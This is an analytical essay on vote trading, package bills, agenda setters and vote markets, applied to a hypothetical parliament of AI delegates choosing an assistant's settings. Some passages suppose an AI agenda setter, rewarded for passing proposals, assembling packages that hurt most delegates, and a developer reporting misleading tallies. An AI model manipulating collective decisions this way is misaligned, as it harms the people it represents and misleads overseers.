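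Most of the additional vetoes came from members whose own bill would be first in the separate votes. They blocked the offer 47 per cent of the time before open ballots and 25 per cent of the time before secret ones, compared with 16 and 20 per cent for the other members. They also learned to block more often before open ballots, where their veto rate rose from about 20 per cent in the early rounds to about 70 per cent in the late ones. They were right to block, because refusing earned them 7.5 points on average and accepting would have earned 6. After a refusal, the owner of the second bill ended up with 5.4 points and the owner of the third with 2.3.

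The other two did hold a grudge. In open-ballot committees that had rejected the joint offer, members supported the first bill less often than members of committees that had never received one, but the effect was too small to make the vetoes unprofitable.

For a value parliament, this is more worrying than a trade that goes wrong. The Konstanz committees turned down an arrangement that was good for everybody because one member expected to profit from later trades, even though nobody had promised that member anything. Similarly, adopting all three of the assistant's settings is a Pareto improvement on rejecting them, but A and B would do better by trading with each other.

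### Who decides the order

The chairs in the follow-up experiment understood the advantage of going first. They put their own proposal first in 61 per cent of cases, second in 31 per cent and last in 8 per cent, and they chose first place more often as the rounds went on. In theory, controlling the order should not help the chair of a committee of selfish members, because they would reject every proposal in any order.

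Other members' support depended on their place in the order. With open ballots, members in last place supported the first proposal 60 per cent of the time when it was the chair's and 76 per cent when it was an ordinary member's. With secret ballots, where the chair couldn't identify them, the figures were 19 and 48 per cent. But members in second place supported the chair more often, so punishment by those in last place didn't stop chairs from favouring themselves.

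Chairs were also somewhat more generous than Fischbacher and Schudy might have feared. In secret ballots, chairs whose proposal had passed first supported the third proposal 48 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for ordinary members in the same position. The most proposals passed when chairs put their own second and supported someone else's first, but few chairs did this consistently.

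Bostrom's parliament has no rule for who sets the agenda, and these results suggest that the omission matters even if the agenda setter controls only the order of the votes. Choosing the order at random would at least spread the advantage. Holding all the votes at once would remove it, and would also remove the chance to reward a supporter in the same session.

The experiments used small committees in which everyone's preferences were public and equally strong. Fischbacher and Schudy expect that trust might matter less in larger bodies, with unequal stakes or with secret preferences. They also cite a 2011 experiment by Casella in which members didn't know each other's preferences and voted in secret. The chairs used the order of votes to signal what they cared about, and there was little opportunity for trades based on trust. But real legislators can talk to each other, which might strengthen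 trust.

### Paying for a result

Lazrak and Zhang (2025), in *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency*, analysed promises that depend on the result of a vote rather than on how anyone votes. One member promises to transfer something of value to another if a reform passes, or if it fails. The recipient keeps his own vote and casts it however suits him best. The promise makes voting the agreed way in his own interest, so he has no temptation to cheat and nobody needs to know who voted for what.

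Their model covers a single reform whose total benefits exceed its total costs. Members may make binding promises in groups of any size, and may withdraw a promise only with the recipient's consent. An arrangement is an equilibrium if no group could make all its members better off by changing its promises.

Setting P, for example, gives A 5, while B loses 1 and C loses 2. A needs one more vote, so it might promise B slightly more than 1 if P passes. That deal wouldn't last, because C would then offer B up to 2 if P fails. To be safe, A has to promise 3 in total, which equals the combined losses of B and C. They then have no joint reason to stop P, and A still keeps 5 − 3 = 2.

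If C stood to lose 5 on P instead of 2, A would have to promise 6 to get a setting worth only 5 to A, so P would fail. A and B would swap ballots whether C lost 2 or 5. Promises about results can therefore make traders take outsiders' losses into account, as Coleman hoped.

Lazrak and Zhang proved that such equilibria exist under simple majority, larger majorities and unanimity, and that the reform always passes in them. Members who gain a lot from the reform pay members who gain little or lose. Sometimes payments are needed even when the reform already has enough votes, because its strongest supporters have to stop opponents from luring away lukewarm supporters.

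There are usually many equilibria, and some don't protect everyone. In the example, A could pay all 3 to B. C would still lose 2, and could no longer offer B enough to change sides. The result also depends on the rule against withdrawing promises. Lazrak and Zhang found that without that rule, there may be no equilibrium.

The model's transfers work like money, in that they can be of any size and everyone values them on the same scale. Lazrak and Zhang mention legislative favours as one form they could take, but a delegate that can offer only its votes on other issues has something much less flexible than money. Votes come in whole units, can change the results on those other issues and can hurt other delegations. The model also assumes that promises must be kept, so it does not explain why anyone keeps them.

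### Looking for trades in voting records

Legislators who trade votes usually want to hide it. Voting for a bill that their own party and supporters dislike is already hard to explain, and admitting that they did it in exchange for another legislator's vote would make it harder. Casella and Macé note that nobody has direct measures of vote trading, so researchers have to infer it from records that show only who voted for what.

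In early statistical work in the 1990s, Thomas Stratmann looked for vote trades on particular bills in the US Congress, including farm legislation, and found evidence of them. His method requires knowing in advance which members had an interest in which provisions and where to suspect a deal, so it gives convincing evidence about the bills it covers but none about other bills.

Personal ties may take the place of enforcement, since people are more likely to trust someone they know. Lazrak and Zhang cite evidence of vote trading based on personal connections in the US Senate (Lauren Cohen and Christopher Malloy, 2014) and in Congress (Marco Battaglini and colleagues, 2023). They also cite a study of Britain's railway mania in the 1840s, when companies needed an Act of Parliament to build a line. Parliament had rules to keep members' personal interests out of these decisions, but the study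 found signs that members still traded votes for private gain.

Guerrero and Matter (2016), in *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading*, tried to measure trading across a whole legislature. They used more than 9 million individual votes from 40 years of the US Congress, along with records of who sponsored each bill. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate each legislator's position on a single political scale from votes with wide margins, where there is little reason to trade and members probably vote sincerely.
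2. Use that position to predict how the legislator would vote on bills that were decided by five votes or fewer. A "yes" from someone whom the model strongly expected to vote "no" counts as a deviation.
3. Treat the bill's sponsors and co-sponsors as the people who benefited from the deviation.
4. Look for pairs of legislators who each deviated in favour of a bill that the other had sponsored, and keep the pairs in which both appear to have gained.

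Some deviations will match up by chance. Guerrero and Matter therefore simulated Congress thousands of times with members deviating at random, and built an index that is 0 when there is no more reciprocity than chance would produce and 1 when reciprocity is at its maximum. The table shows their results.

| Measure | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity index | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| Legislators with an apparent trade | 140 (37%) | 538 (31%) |
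| Bills with an apparent trade | 173 (6.0%) | 228 (2.1%) |
| Votes that appear to be traded | 810 (0.07%) | 4,114 (0.05%) |
| Share of these votes between parties | 63% | 42% |
| Average years between a pair's votes | 4.8 | 4.2 |

Over a third of senators and nearly a third of representatives seem to have traded at least once, but apparent trades account for fewer than one vote in a thousand. The higher figures for the Senate fit the idea that trading needs long relationships, since senators serve six-year terms and representatives serve two. In the most recent congresses, trading declined sharply within and between parties while political polarisation was very high.

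These figures could be too low. The method leaves out votes against a bill, deals among larger groups, favours exchanged before a formal vote, and trades within a single bill. It also covers only close votes, although Guerrero and Matter accept that legislators who can't be sure of everyone's support may prefer to arrange a comfortable margin.

They could also be too high. Guerrero and Matter say they can't tell whether any particular pair of votes was a real trade. Two senators from farm states who belong to different parties may each support the other's farm bill because local farmers want it, and both votes would look surprising on a single left–right scale. The simulation does not rule this out, because it treats deviations as independent chance events, while these two have a common cause. The long gap between the votes in an average pair adds to the doubt, since few legislators can wait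 more than four years for a favour to be returned.

The counts in the table also depend on how surprising a vote must be to count as a deviation. Guerrero and Matter chose the loosest threshold at which the index was still positive and statistically significant, to keep as much information as possible. Of the thresholds that meet this test, the loosest also lets in the most false trades.

The studies give good reason to believe that legislators trade votes without enforceable contracts. But these studies are a poor guide to how often this happens, because any estimate of hidden trades depends heavily on what the researcher counts as an untraded vote.

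Voting records show even less about welfare. They don't capture how strong preferences are, so researchers can't tell how much the losing side lost or whether a trade raised the utilitarian sum. Guerrero and Matter deliberately leave the costs and benefits of trading aside. They point out that ending the 2013 government shutdown, which cost the United States at least 0.3 per cent of that quarter's output, required cooperation across parties, and that the same kind of cooperation may serve special interests at the expense of others. Their records don't contain the information needed to distinguish the two cases.

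### Delegates that could bind themselves

Software delegates would not have to rely on trust. If one program runs the whole parliament, it can record a trade when two delegates agree to it and later cast both votes accordingly. Riker and Brams assumed for convenience that delegates swap ballots, and that assumption would then be accurate. Trades would hold whatever the order of the votes, even if the delegates were neither patient nor grateful.

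This would make every trade reliable, including the harmful ones. If the selfish voters in the Riker–Brams example could only promise their votes and knew which vote was last, they would make none of their trades and each keep their payoff of 2. Enforcement lets delegates make deals that would benefit all of them, but it also lets pairs of delegates lock in losses for everyone else.

A designer could look for something between unenforced promises and irrevocable ones. McKelvey and Ordeshook tried one version in their 1980 experiments, where trades were binding but, in some sessions, could be cancelled if everyone involved agreed. Fischbacher and Schudy report that the subjects fell into the pattern Riker and Brams had predicted, in which trades leave the whole committee worse off. In the sessions that allowed cancellation, such outcomes eventually disappeared, either because the members cancelled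 all the trades or because a majority imposed the result it liked best.

Cancellation by consent is easy to build into software, and it helps when everyone regrets the trades. It does not help C after A and B have traded, because A and B have no regrets. To protect C, a parliament would have to give outsiders some say before a trade became binding.

Some delegates might keep their word without any enforcement. A delegate for a moral outlook that forbids breaking promises should support Q even after P has passed, so others would be more willing to trade with it and let its issue go first. A delegate for an outlook that judges each act by its consequences might cheat whenever cheating did more good, and the other delegates would know this. Without enforcement, bargaining power would depend partly on what each outlook teaches about promises, which has little to do with how many people hold it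 or how much they care.

Researchers don't yet know whether language models acting as delegates would keep promises that nobody enforced. Ali's games with GPT-4.1 don't answer this because they didn't allow trades across issues. The Konstanz design could be adapted to test it, with three models, three issues and a known order of votes. The most informative results would be how often a model still supported the others after its own issue had passed, and whether this changed when ballots were secret. The test would also have to compare committees of identical models with mixed ones, because copies of one model might cooperate more readily than models from different developers.

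## Packages of issues and the power of whoever assembles them

The animal-welfare advocates (B) can't rely on the traditionalists (A) to support Q, the meat-recipe setting, once P, the setting about mocking religion, has passed. They can avoid this by putting both settings to a single vote. The package passes or fails as a whole, so A has no promise to break, and both delegations can vote for it because both gain from it. Casella and Macé treat such packaging as an implicit form of vote trading, and credit Buchanan and Tullock with recognising it.

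Someone has to decide what goes into the package. In the shared assistant example, every combination of two or more settings would win a vote against adopting nothing.

| Package | A | B | C | Vote | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | +4 | +4 | −4 | 2–1 | +4 |
| P and R | +4 | −2 | +3 | 2–1 | +5 |
| Q and R | −2 | +4 | +3 | 2–1 | +5 |
| P, Q and R | +3 | +3 | +1 | 3–0 | +7 |

When delegations trade votes, the one left out of the first deal loses. If the issues are put to a single vote as a package, whoever assembles the package chooses the loser. That person can also choose a package that leaves some delegations better off and none worse off, which separate votes could not achieve. Packages can therefore do a lot of good if the person assembling them chooses well.

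A package can also carry something that no delegate wants. Casella and Macé describe an agenda setter, the person who decides what comes to a vote, who adds an unpopular proposal to a package with votes to spare. Suppose setting S lets the developer use conversations for advertising, and is worth −3 to each delegation. A package of P, Q and S is worth 1 each to A and B and −7 to C, so it passes by two to one. Vote trading alone would not have produced S, because no delegate had a reason to trade for votes in its favor. They note that this practice is especially common in corporate governance.

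### Passing what everyone rejects

An agenda setter can do even better by cutting issues into parts before packaging them. Câmara and Eguia (2017), in *Slicing and Bundling*, give an example with three voters and three issues: education, gun control and taxes. Each issue is worth 3 to one voter and −2 to each of the other two. The setter has no vote and wants all three to pass.

The example assumes that a fraction of a policy is worth that fraction of the whole policy's value. Half of the education policy is therefore worth 1.5 to voter 1 and half of the gun control policy is worth −1, so a bill containing both halves is worth 0.5 to him.

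| Put to the vote | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | +3 | −2 | −2 | fails 1–2 |
| Gun control | −2 | +3 | −2 | fails 1–2 |
| Taxes | −2 | −2 | +3 | fails 1–2 |
| All three in one bill | −1 | −1 | −1 | fails 0–3 |
| Education and gun control in one bill | +1 | +1 | −4 | passes 2–1 |
| Half of education, half of gun control | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2 | passes 2–1 |
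| Half of education, half of taxes | +0.5 | −2 | +0.5 | passes 2–1 |
| Half of gun control, half of taxes | −2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | passes 2–1 |

A setter who packages whole issues can get at most two of the three enacted. The three half-and-half bills together enact all three issues and leave every voter with 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 = −1, the same result that all three voters rejected when it came as one bill.

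As in the Riker–Brams paradox, each voter gains twice and loses more the third time, but here someone planned the outcome. Foresight does not help the voters because, as with unenforced promises, reasoning back from the last vote leads each of them to judge every bill on its own merits. A pact to reject every bill would spare each voter a net loss of 1, but voters 1 and 2 could then each gain 0.5 by breaking it to pass the bill they share.

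Câmara and Eguia extend this to any number of voters and issues. The setter never needs more bills than there are issues. Under simple majority rule, the setter's best agenda leaves a majority of voters no better off than if nothing had passed, and some of them may be worse off. If a majority did gain, the setter could add more of the unpopular material to a bill and still pass it.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

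- Preferences are separable, and the setter knows them and can divide every issue as finely as necessary.
- The setter wants every issue on the list to pass.
- A majority would rather have nothing than the whole list, but at least one possible bill would win a majority.
- No voter values two issues exactly equally.

The three-voter example breaks the last condition because each voter values two issues at −2. Changing one of those values to −2.01 for each voter would satisfy the condition, and all three bills would still pass. According to Casella and Macé, the majority is strictly worse off if the setter's best agenda contains at least two bills that pass.

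### Defeating what most people want

Packages can also block popular proposals. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) discusses a paradox that can arise with only five voters and three issues. Suppose two voters support all three issues, and each of the other three supports a different one. Every issue then has a majority of three to two. But those other three voters each oppose two of the three issues, so they vote against the package and it fails three to two.

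Jones, Chervenak and Christakis (2023), in *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*, investigated how far a hostile agenda setter could exploit bundling. The setter knows every voter's preferences and always wants the opposite of what the majority wants. Voters gain or lose 1 on each issue, and support a package if they like more than half of it. In one constructed example with 13 voters and 21 issues, the setter puts the 11 popular issues in one package and the 10 unpopular ones in another. Only two voters support the popular package, and only three oppose the unpopular one.

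The technique comes from gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one side. The setter gives a few voters far more of what they like than they need to vote yes, and spreads the rest so that everyone else gets slightly too little and votes no.

To see whether ordinary preferences are vulnerable too, Jones and colleagues used answers from the 2020 American National Election Studies on 11 issues, including immigration, a ban on assault-style weapons and a universal basic income. They drew 1,000 imaginary committees, each with 10 Democrats, 10 Republicans and 11 others, and searched the possible ways of dividing the issues into packages. In every committee, some division defeated the majority on most of the issues, usually seven or eight of the 11 and ten in the worst case.

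These figures show what a perfectly informed setter could do, not how often anyone does it. Jones and colleagues dropped every respondent who was neutral on any of the 11 issues, leaving about a tenth of the sample, so the committees consist of unusually opinionated people. They also suggest that a high proportion of existing law would lack majority support if legislators voted on its parts separately, but showing that such laws are possible does not show that they are common.

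In the *Wall Street Journal* article *Why Trump's 'One Big Beautiful Bill' Is Bad for Democracy*, Jones and Christakis (2025) applied the results to Donald Trump's plan to put immigration, energy and tax measures in a single law. They wrote that a setter can exploit a voter who cares deeply about one issue, such as tax cuts, by attaching several others that matter less to him. That is plausible, but their simulations contain no such voters. Jones and colleagues deliberately gave every issue the same weight to remove the temptation to trade votes, and they leave open how trading and packaging interact.

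Equal weights can also make overriding the majority look worse than it is. If everyone cares equally about every issue, siding with the majority always gives the highest utilitarian sum, but it may not when intensities differ. The package of P, Q and R overrides a majority on all three settings, which is the worst possible score on the paper's main measure, yet every delegation gains from it.

### Writing the agenda as the votes come in

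Câmara and Eguia's setter announces the whole agenda in advance. A setter who can wait for each result before making the next proposal may be even more powerful. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a parliament in which the setter proposes a replacement for the current plan in each round, and the voters choose between the two. The plan that wins the last round takes effect.

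Their example has four plans, here called J, K, L and M. The setter ranks them in that order. Voter 1 ranks them M, J, K, L, voter 2 ranks them K, L, M, J, and voter 3 ranks them L, M, J, K. The current plan is M, which all three voters prefer to J.

| Round | Current plan | Proposal | Final result if it passes | Final result if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | L | J | K |
| 2 | L | K | J | K |
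| 3 | K | J | J | K |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer J to K, so they vote for the proposal in every round and the setter gets J. They would like to keep M, but voting against L in the first round wouldn't achieve that, because the setter would propose L again in the second round and K in the third.

Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, a setter gets their favourite plan from any starting point if and only if every other plan has an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. If policies vary continuously, as budgets do, this condition almost always holds once there are at least three dimensions. A setter with only one or two dimensions may therefore gain by adding another issue, even one already settled to the setter's liking. With a fixed list of options, the condition may or may not hold.

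The setter's power depends on a deadline. Ali and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which letting voters reconsider a decision indefinitely severely limited the setter. They conclude that a setter has an incentive to invent a deadline where none exists.

### Who would write a value parliament's agenda

None of this published work concerns an AI parliament, so applying it to one requires inference. The obvious candidates for agenda setter are the developer and the AI itself. Either would turn many possible behaviours into questions for the delegates and, like the setters in these models, would have no vote.

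The assumptions that seem least realistic for a human legislature could be nearly true for software delegates. A committee chair can only guess how members will react to a bill, but a developer running the delegates could ask them about thousands of draft packages and present the one that leads to the result it wants. An assistant's settings are also easier to divide than most laws. The assistant could decline to mock religion in half of its languages, or keep no records for half of its users, and each delegation might value half of a setting about half as much as the whole.

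If a developer rewarded an AI for getting as many proposals as possible through the parliament, the AI would have the same objective as Câmara and Eguia's setter. It could then find packages that hurt most of the delegations, even if it wasn't malicious and nobody had asked for that.

Even a large majority vote on a package may not reflect majority views on the separate issues. Jones and colleagues construct a package of nine issues that seven voters reject unanimously, although a majority supports seven of the nine. A developer could therefore truthfully report overwhelming votes even though the majority of delegates lost on most issues. To detect this, an outside auditor would need the delegates' views on each issue as well as the final tallies.

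Controlling what voters learn is another way to exercise this power. Câmara and Eguia prove that the problem of dividing policies into packages is mathematically identical to that of winning approval for a single proposal by choosing which tests voters see the results of. Dividing up the policies corresponds to dividing the possible facts among the test results. A developer that let others set the agenda but prepared the delegates' briefings could therefore have much the same influence over a proposal whose effects were uncertain.

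Even an honest developer has to decide what counts as one issue. In *Voting on multiple issues*, Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2019) show that, in their model, a well-chosen redefinition of the issues raises welfare. For example, voters deciding two budgets could vote on the total and how to divide it instead of on each budget separately. Either ballot can produce any pair of budgets, but majority voting may choose a different pair under each. Forbidding the developer to reframe issues would therefore rule out such welfare gains.

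### Limits on the agenda setter

The simplest restriction is a single-subject rule, which allows only one subject in each bill. The Independent Institute's *Single Subject Bills* argues for it by comparing a bill that covers several subjects to a box of fifty nails that a customer has to buy to get six. Jones and Christakis also favour separate bills, and argue that legislators would still have plenty of detail to bargain over within each subject. Neither piece tests how such a rule works in practice.

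The rule would stop Câmara and Eguia's setter, since half an issue on its own fails by the same two-to-one margin as the whole. It would also rule out the package of P, Q and R, but somebody would still have to decide where one subject ends and the next begins. Separate votes can themselves cause the harm. Casella and Macé report that Kadane studied issues that each have majority support but hurt their opponents so much that everyone loses overall. The altered Riker–Brams table, in which every 3 becomes a 1, is one such case, and a single package of its six proposals would fail unanimously.

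A more flexible rule would allow packages but let any delegate demand separate votes. The civil libertarians would use it against the package of P and Q, and both settings would fail. The outsider on each of the half-and-half bills would use it too. But the package of all three settings would survive, because no delegation prefers the untraded result. A and B might be tempted to split off only R, since P and Q alone would give them 4 each. But C would then demand separate votes on P and Q, which would leave everyone with 0, so A and B do better to leave the package alone.

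This protection works because it gives each delegate a veto over packages, but in a parliament with hundreds of delegates, somebody would probably object to every package. Requiring a majority to approve a split would solve that problem but leave C unprotected, because A and B would vote against separating P and Q.

Partly splitting a package can make the outcome worse. In an example from Jones and colleagues, three of seven voters like only one half of a package, three like only the other half, and one likes everything. The whole package fails by six to one, but each half passes by four to three. When they randomly split random packages in two, the split reversed the decision on every issue in roughly 3 to 9 per cent of cases, depending on the numbers of voters and issues.

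Drawing packages by lot prevents anyone from designing them to target particular delegates, and Jones and colleagues found that random packages do slightly more good than harm on average. With 101 voters and 101 evenly contested issues, their formula gives an average gain of about 0.006 per voter per issue for a single package of all the issues, on a scale from −1 to 1. Separate votes would yield about 0.08. Dividing the issues at random into several packages multiplies the gain by roughly the square root of the number of packages, so four packages do about twice as well as one. A lottery is therefore a reasonable way to save time when a parliament has too many issues to vote on separately. However, it can't deliberately match up intense minorities, which is the main reason a parliament that wants to take intensity into account would use packages.

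Câmara and Eguia prove that if all voters rank the issues in the same order and agree on which are better than nothing, none of them would be worse off under a unanimity rule or a limit of one bill per agenda. Delegates for rival value systems would rarely agree that closely. In the three-voter example, the voters disagree, and a setter limited to one bill would include all of education, all of gun control and half of taxes. Voters 1 and 2 would break even, which is enough to win their votes in this model, and voter 3 would end with −2.5. The limit therefore helps the first two but leaves the third worse off than the −1 he gets from three bills. A unanimity rule protects all three, because each issue does the group more harm than good overall, so any bill would leave at least one voter with a loss, and that voter would block it.

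These rules restrict how the setter may arrange the issues, but none controls which issues reach the list. A parliament could share that power by letting every delegation add issues, although some might then make proposals just to win concessions for withdrawing them.

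## Vote shares and vote prices in place of a majority threshold

Much of the trouble with vote trading comes from the majority threshold. In a parliament of 101 delegates, only the 51st vote for a proposal has any value, because it decides the result. This is why the civil libertarians (C) have nothing left to trade once the traditionalists (A) and the animal-welfare advocates (B) have swapped votes.

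Economists have studied two ways around this. One keeps the threshold but lets people sell their votes, so that those who care most can buy them. The other removes the threshold and gives each option a weight equal to its share of the votes.

### Why no price clears the market

In an ordinary market, the price settles where buyers want as much as sellers offer. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* gives an example with no such price, which Casella and Macé retell with different names. Ann gains 12 if a proposal passes, Alex gains 10 and Bob loses 30. The proposal passes by two votes to one, although the three lose 8 in total. If Bob bought the other two votes for 13 each, all three would be better off. He would pay 26 to avoid a loss of 30, and Ann and Alex would each get 13 instead of 12 and 10.

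But Bob needs only one extra vote for a majority, so he won't pay for two. Every price then fails:

- Above 12, Ann and Alex both want to sell, and Bob wants one vote at most.
- Between 10 and 12, Alex sells to Bob. Ann's vote can then change nothing, so she will sell it for whatever she can get, and nobody wants it.
- Below 10, neither Ann nor Alex will give up a vote that decides the result, but Bob still wants to buy one.

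The problem remains even if nobody knows which side the others are on. Ann then can't be sure that her vote is worthless, but whoever buys one vote holds two of the three and decides the outcome, so the last vote is worthless whatever its owner believes. The three won't all keep their own votes either. If each of the others is equally likely to be on either side, a voter gets their way three times in four by keeping one vote, always by buying a second, and half the time by selling. A vote is therefore worth a quarter of its owner's stake, which is 7.5 to Bob and 2.5 to Alex. Bob wants to buy at any price below 7.5 and Alex wants to sell at any price above 2.5, so at least one of them wants to trade at every price.

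### An equilibrium with one buyer

*Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, by Alessandra Casella, Aniol Llorente-Saguer and Thomas Palfrey, solves this by relaxing the definition of equilibrium so that supply has to equal demand only on average. Voters may choose at random between buying and selling, and when the orders don't match, a lottery decides whose orders go through.

If nobody knows the others' sides, the price in the example is 3. Alex offers to sell his vote, Bob tries to buy one, and Ann is equally likely to sell or buy, so supply and demand both average 1.5 votes. Bob gets the vote he needs whenever Ann sells and half the time when she tries to buy, so he controls the decision three-quarters of the time.

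The same pattern holds in larger groups. Everyone except the two voters with the highest intensity offers to sell. Those two try to buy enough votes for a majority, though one or both sometimes sell instead. When the highest intensity is clearly above the second-highest, v, the price of a vote is v/(n + 1), where n is the number of voters. With 101 voters, the 50 extra votes needed for a majority cost slightly less than half of v, and each seller gets less than 1 per cent of v. Whenever trade takes place, one voter ends up with a majority and decides alone.

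Sometimes that helps: when Bob stands to lose 30, the utilitarian sum is higher if he gets his way. But if he stood to lose only 15, all three would behave the same way, and he would still control the decision three times in four, even though Ann and Alex together care more than he does.

In large groups the market does worse than majority voting without trade. Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey prove this for any distribution of intensities, provided that how much people care is unrelated to which side they take. Among 101 voters who are each equally likely to take either side, a voter has about a 54 per cent chance of being on the winning side of an ordinary majority vote. In the market, that chance falls to 50.5 per cent, because a voter picked at random has one chance in 101 of becoming the dictator and otherwise agrees with the dictator half the time. The dictator cares more than most,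 but one person's gain adds little to the total for a large group. If intensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the market does worse at every group size. With 501 voters, it does better only if the keenest voter cares at least about 20 times as much as the average of the others.

They tested the theory in 2009 on 56 Caltech students, in committees of five and nine. Students overpaid for votes at first, but prices fell towards the predicted range as they gained experience. Dictators emerged less often than the theory predicts, though in committees of five their frequency rose to 80 per cent by the late rounds. Committees' total earnings were close to the theory's predictions.

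### Known minorities and rising prices

In a value parliament, delegates usually know who is in the minority. Casella and Turban studied a vote market with this feature in 2014, and Casella and Macé describe the result. The voter who cares most on each side tries to buy a majority, so the outcome depends on which of these two people gets the votes. The minority wins more often than would maximize total utility. As the electorate grows, the minority's chance of winning approaches one half, whatever its share of the voters. In a large parliament, a value system with 10 per cent of the delegates would win about half of these contests.

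In a laboratory experiment by Casella, Palfrey and Turban, two voters faced three who took the opposite side. When individuals bought and sold votes in an open market, the minority won more often than would maximize the voters' total payoff, and that total fell below what majority voting would have produced. When one leader negotiated for each side, the minority won too rarely, but the total payoff was higher than under majority voting. Delegations that vote as blocs seem more like the groups with leaders.

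Another remedy is to make each extra vote more expensive than the one before. Under quadratic voting, people buy votes from whoever runs the election and pay the square of the number they buy, so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9. A voter keeps buying until the next vote costs more than it is likely to be worth. Since the cost of one more vote rises in proportion to the number already bought, someone who cares three times as much buys three times as many votes. If all voters believe that an extra vote has the same chance of changing the result, the side that cares more in total wins. Casella and Macé report that in an experiment by Goeree and Zhang, 90 per cent of groups with experience of such a scheme preferred it to majority rule.

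The scheme is open to collusion. One voter pays 100 for ten votes, but two allies can buy five each for a total of 50. Delegates for the same value system would be natural allies. The scheme also needs a currency, which a value parliament does not have. A designer could issue credits, but delegates would value them only if they could spend them on other issues. Casella and Macé find schemes in which voters shift their own votes between issues more promising than any market.

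### Bostrom's device

The parliament that Bostrom proposed in a 2009 post addresses the threshold without any currency. Delegates bargain as if the parliament chose by lottery, with each action's chance equal to its share of the votes. Bostrom calls this "an extra trick" that removes the "artificial 50% threshold". In fact, and "unbeknownst to the delegates", the parliament always takes the action with the most votes. This avoids a drawback of a real lottery, which would sometimes select an option that hardly anybody supports.

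Suppose 60 delegates want option X and 40 want option Y. Each side values its own option at 10 and the other's at 0, and both value a compromise, Z, at 8. Under majority rule, the 60 choose X. If the delegates instead believe that a lottery weighted by vote share will decide, and each side votes for its own option, the 60 expect 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the 40 expect 0.4 × 10 = 4. Both sides therefore prefer Z. Everyone votes for it, and the parliament adopts it without holding a lottery.

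Newberry and Ord adopt this method and call it proportional chances voting. They stress that even a delegation with a strong majority has a reason to make concessions, because each vote that remains for an option it hates adds to that option's chance of winning. They distinguish the method from "random dictator", which picks one voter at random and follows that voter's preference. Both rules give an option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, but under proportional chances voting the delegates bargain first, so the ballot drawn may well name a compromise.

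The device changes nothing when no compromise is available. Without Z, the 60 would vote for X and the 40 for Y, and the parliament would choose X every time, whereas a real lottery would give Y a 40 per cent chance. The device therefore does not help in the LessWrong example, which is a single choice between two options with no possible compromise.

The device also works only if delegates never find out how the parliament really decides. Newberry and Ord accept that members of a real parliament would notice, at least over time, but point out that we can stipulate ignorance in an imaginary one. Ignorance is harder to stipulate for delegates built from language models, which might have been trained on Bostrom's post. Once the 60 delegates know that the option with the most votes always wins, they have no reason to accept Z.

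### The shared assistant with vote shares

The device depends on how delegates bargain when vote shares matter. Under a real vote-share rule, each setting's chance of adoption would equal its share of the votes. Without trades, P (the setting about mocking religion), Q (the one about meat recipes) and R (the one about records) each have one vote in three. The traditionalists expect (5 − 1 − 1)/3 = 1, the animal-welfare advocates also expect 1, and the civil libertarians expect (−2 − 2 + 5)/3 = 1/3.

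If A and B trade votes on P and Q, both settings rise to two-thirds and R stays at one-third. A and B then expect 7/3 each, and C expects −1. C loses 4/3 from the trade, a third of what it loses under majority rule, and the traders' gains also shrink to a third. The rule therefore does not change which trades raise the sum. If C lost 5 instead of 2 on each of P and Q, this trade would lower the sum under either rule.

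With vote shares, C can keep trading. Every vote changes the shares, so a delegate no longer needs a pivotal vote to have something to trade. C can offer its vote on P for A's vote on R, and then its vote on Q for B's vote on R.

| Stage | Chance of P, Q and R | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 7/3 |
| After A and B trade | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | 7/3 | 7/3 | −1 | 11/3 |
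| After A and C trade | 1, 2/3, 2/3 | 11/3 | 5/3 | 0 | 16/3 |
| After B and C trade | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Trading ends with all three settings adopted for certain, which is better for everyone than the result without trades. The order of the trades does not matter, because each trade benefits the delegates who make it whatever else has happened. Under majority rule, the parliament would have stopped after the first trade, with 4, 4 and −4.

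This also shows how Bostrom's device could help C. After the first trade, A already holds two of the three votes on P, and a third is useless under the rule the parliament really follows. But A believes its chance of getting P is only two-thirds, so it gives up its vote on R to raise that chance. All three settings then get every vote, and the parliament adopts them under the most-voted rule. But if bargaining stopped too early, the parliament would adopt P and Q and reject R, and C would get −4 while believing it could expect −1.

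C recovers only because it started above zero. In the last row, every delegation gets three times what it expected without trades, because each setting's chance has risen from one-third to 1. If C lost 3 on each of P and Q, it would start at −1/3, still find both of its own trades profitable, and finish at −1, so it would have preferred a ban on trading.

### The paradox without a threshold

The Riker–Brams paradox also occurs under vote shares. Each of the six proposals in their table has two of the three votes, so without trades each voter expects two-thirds of 2, or 4/3. The three trades that defeated all six proposals under majority rule now cut each proposal's chance to one-third. Each trader still gains 2/3 from each trade, and the outsider loses 2. After all three trades, every voter expects 2/3 instead of 4/3.

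Under majority rule, the voters stopped there. With vote shares, each pair can gain another 1/3 per trader by exchanging their remaining supporting votes. Voter 1, for example, values X at 3 and opposes Z with an intensity of 4, so he gains by giving voter 3 his vote on X in exchange for voter 3's vote on Z. After three more trades, no proposal has any chance of passing, and everyone's payoff is 0.

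Making every vote count therefore gives outsiders a way back into the bargaining, but it also gives harmful trades more room to continue.

### When outsiders break even on average

Xefteris and Ziros (2017), in *Strategic Vote Trading in Power Sharing Systems*, nevertheless found conditions under which trading harms nobody in expectation. They model a two-party election in which a voter's benefit is proportional to their favourite party's share of the votes. Voters can buy and sell votes for money before the election, and only they know which party they prefer and how much they care. In equilibrium everybody trades, and those who care less sell while those who care more buy. According to Casella and Macé, all voters are at least as well off as without trade.

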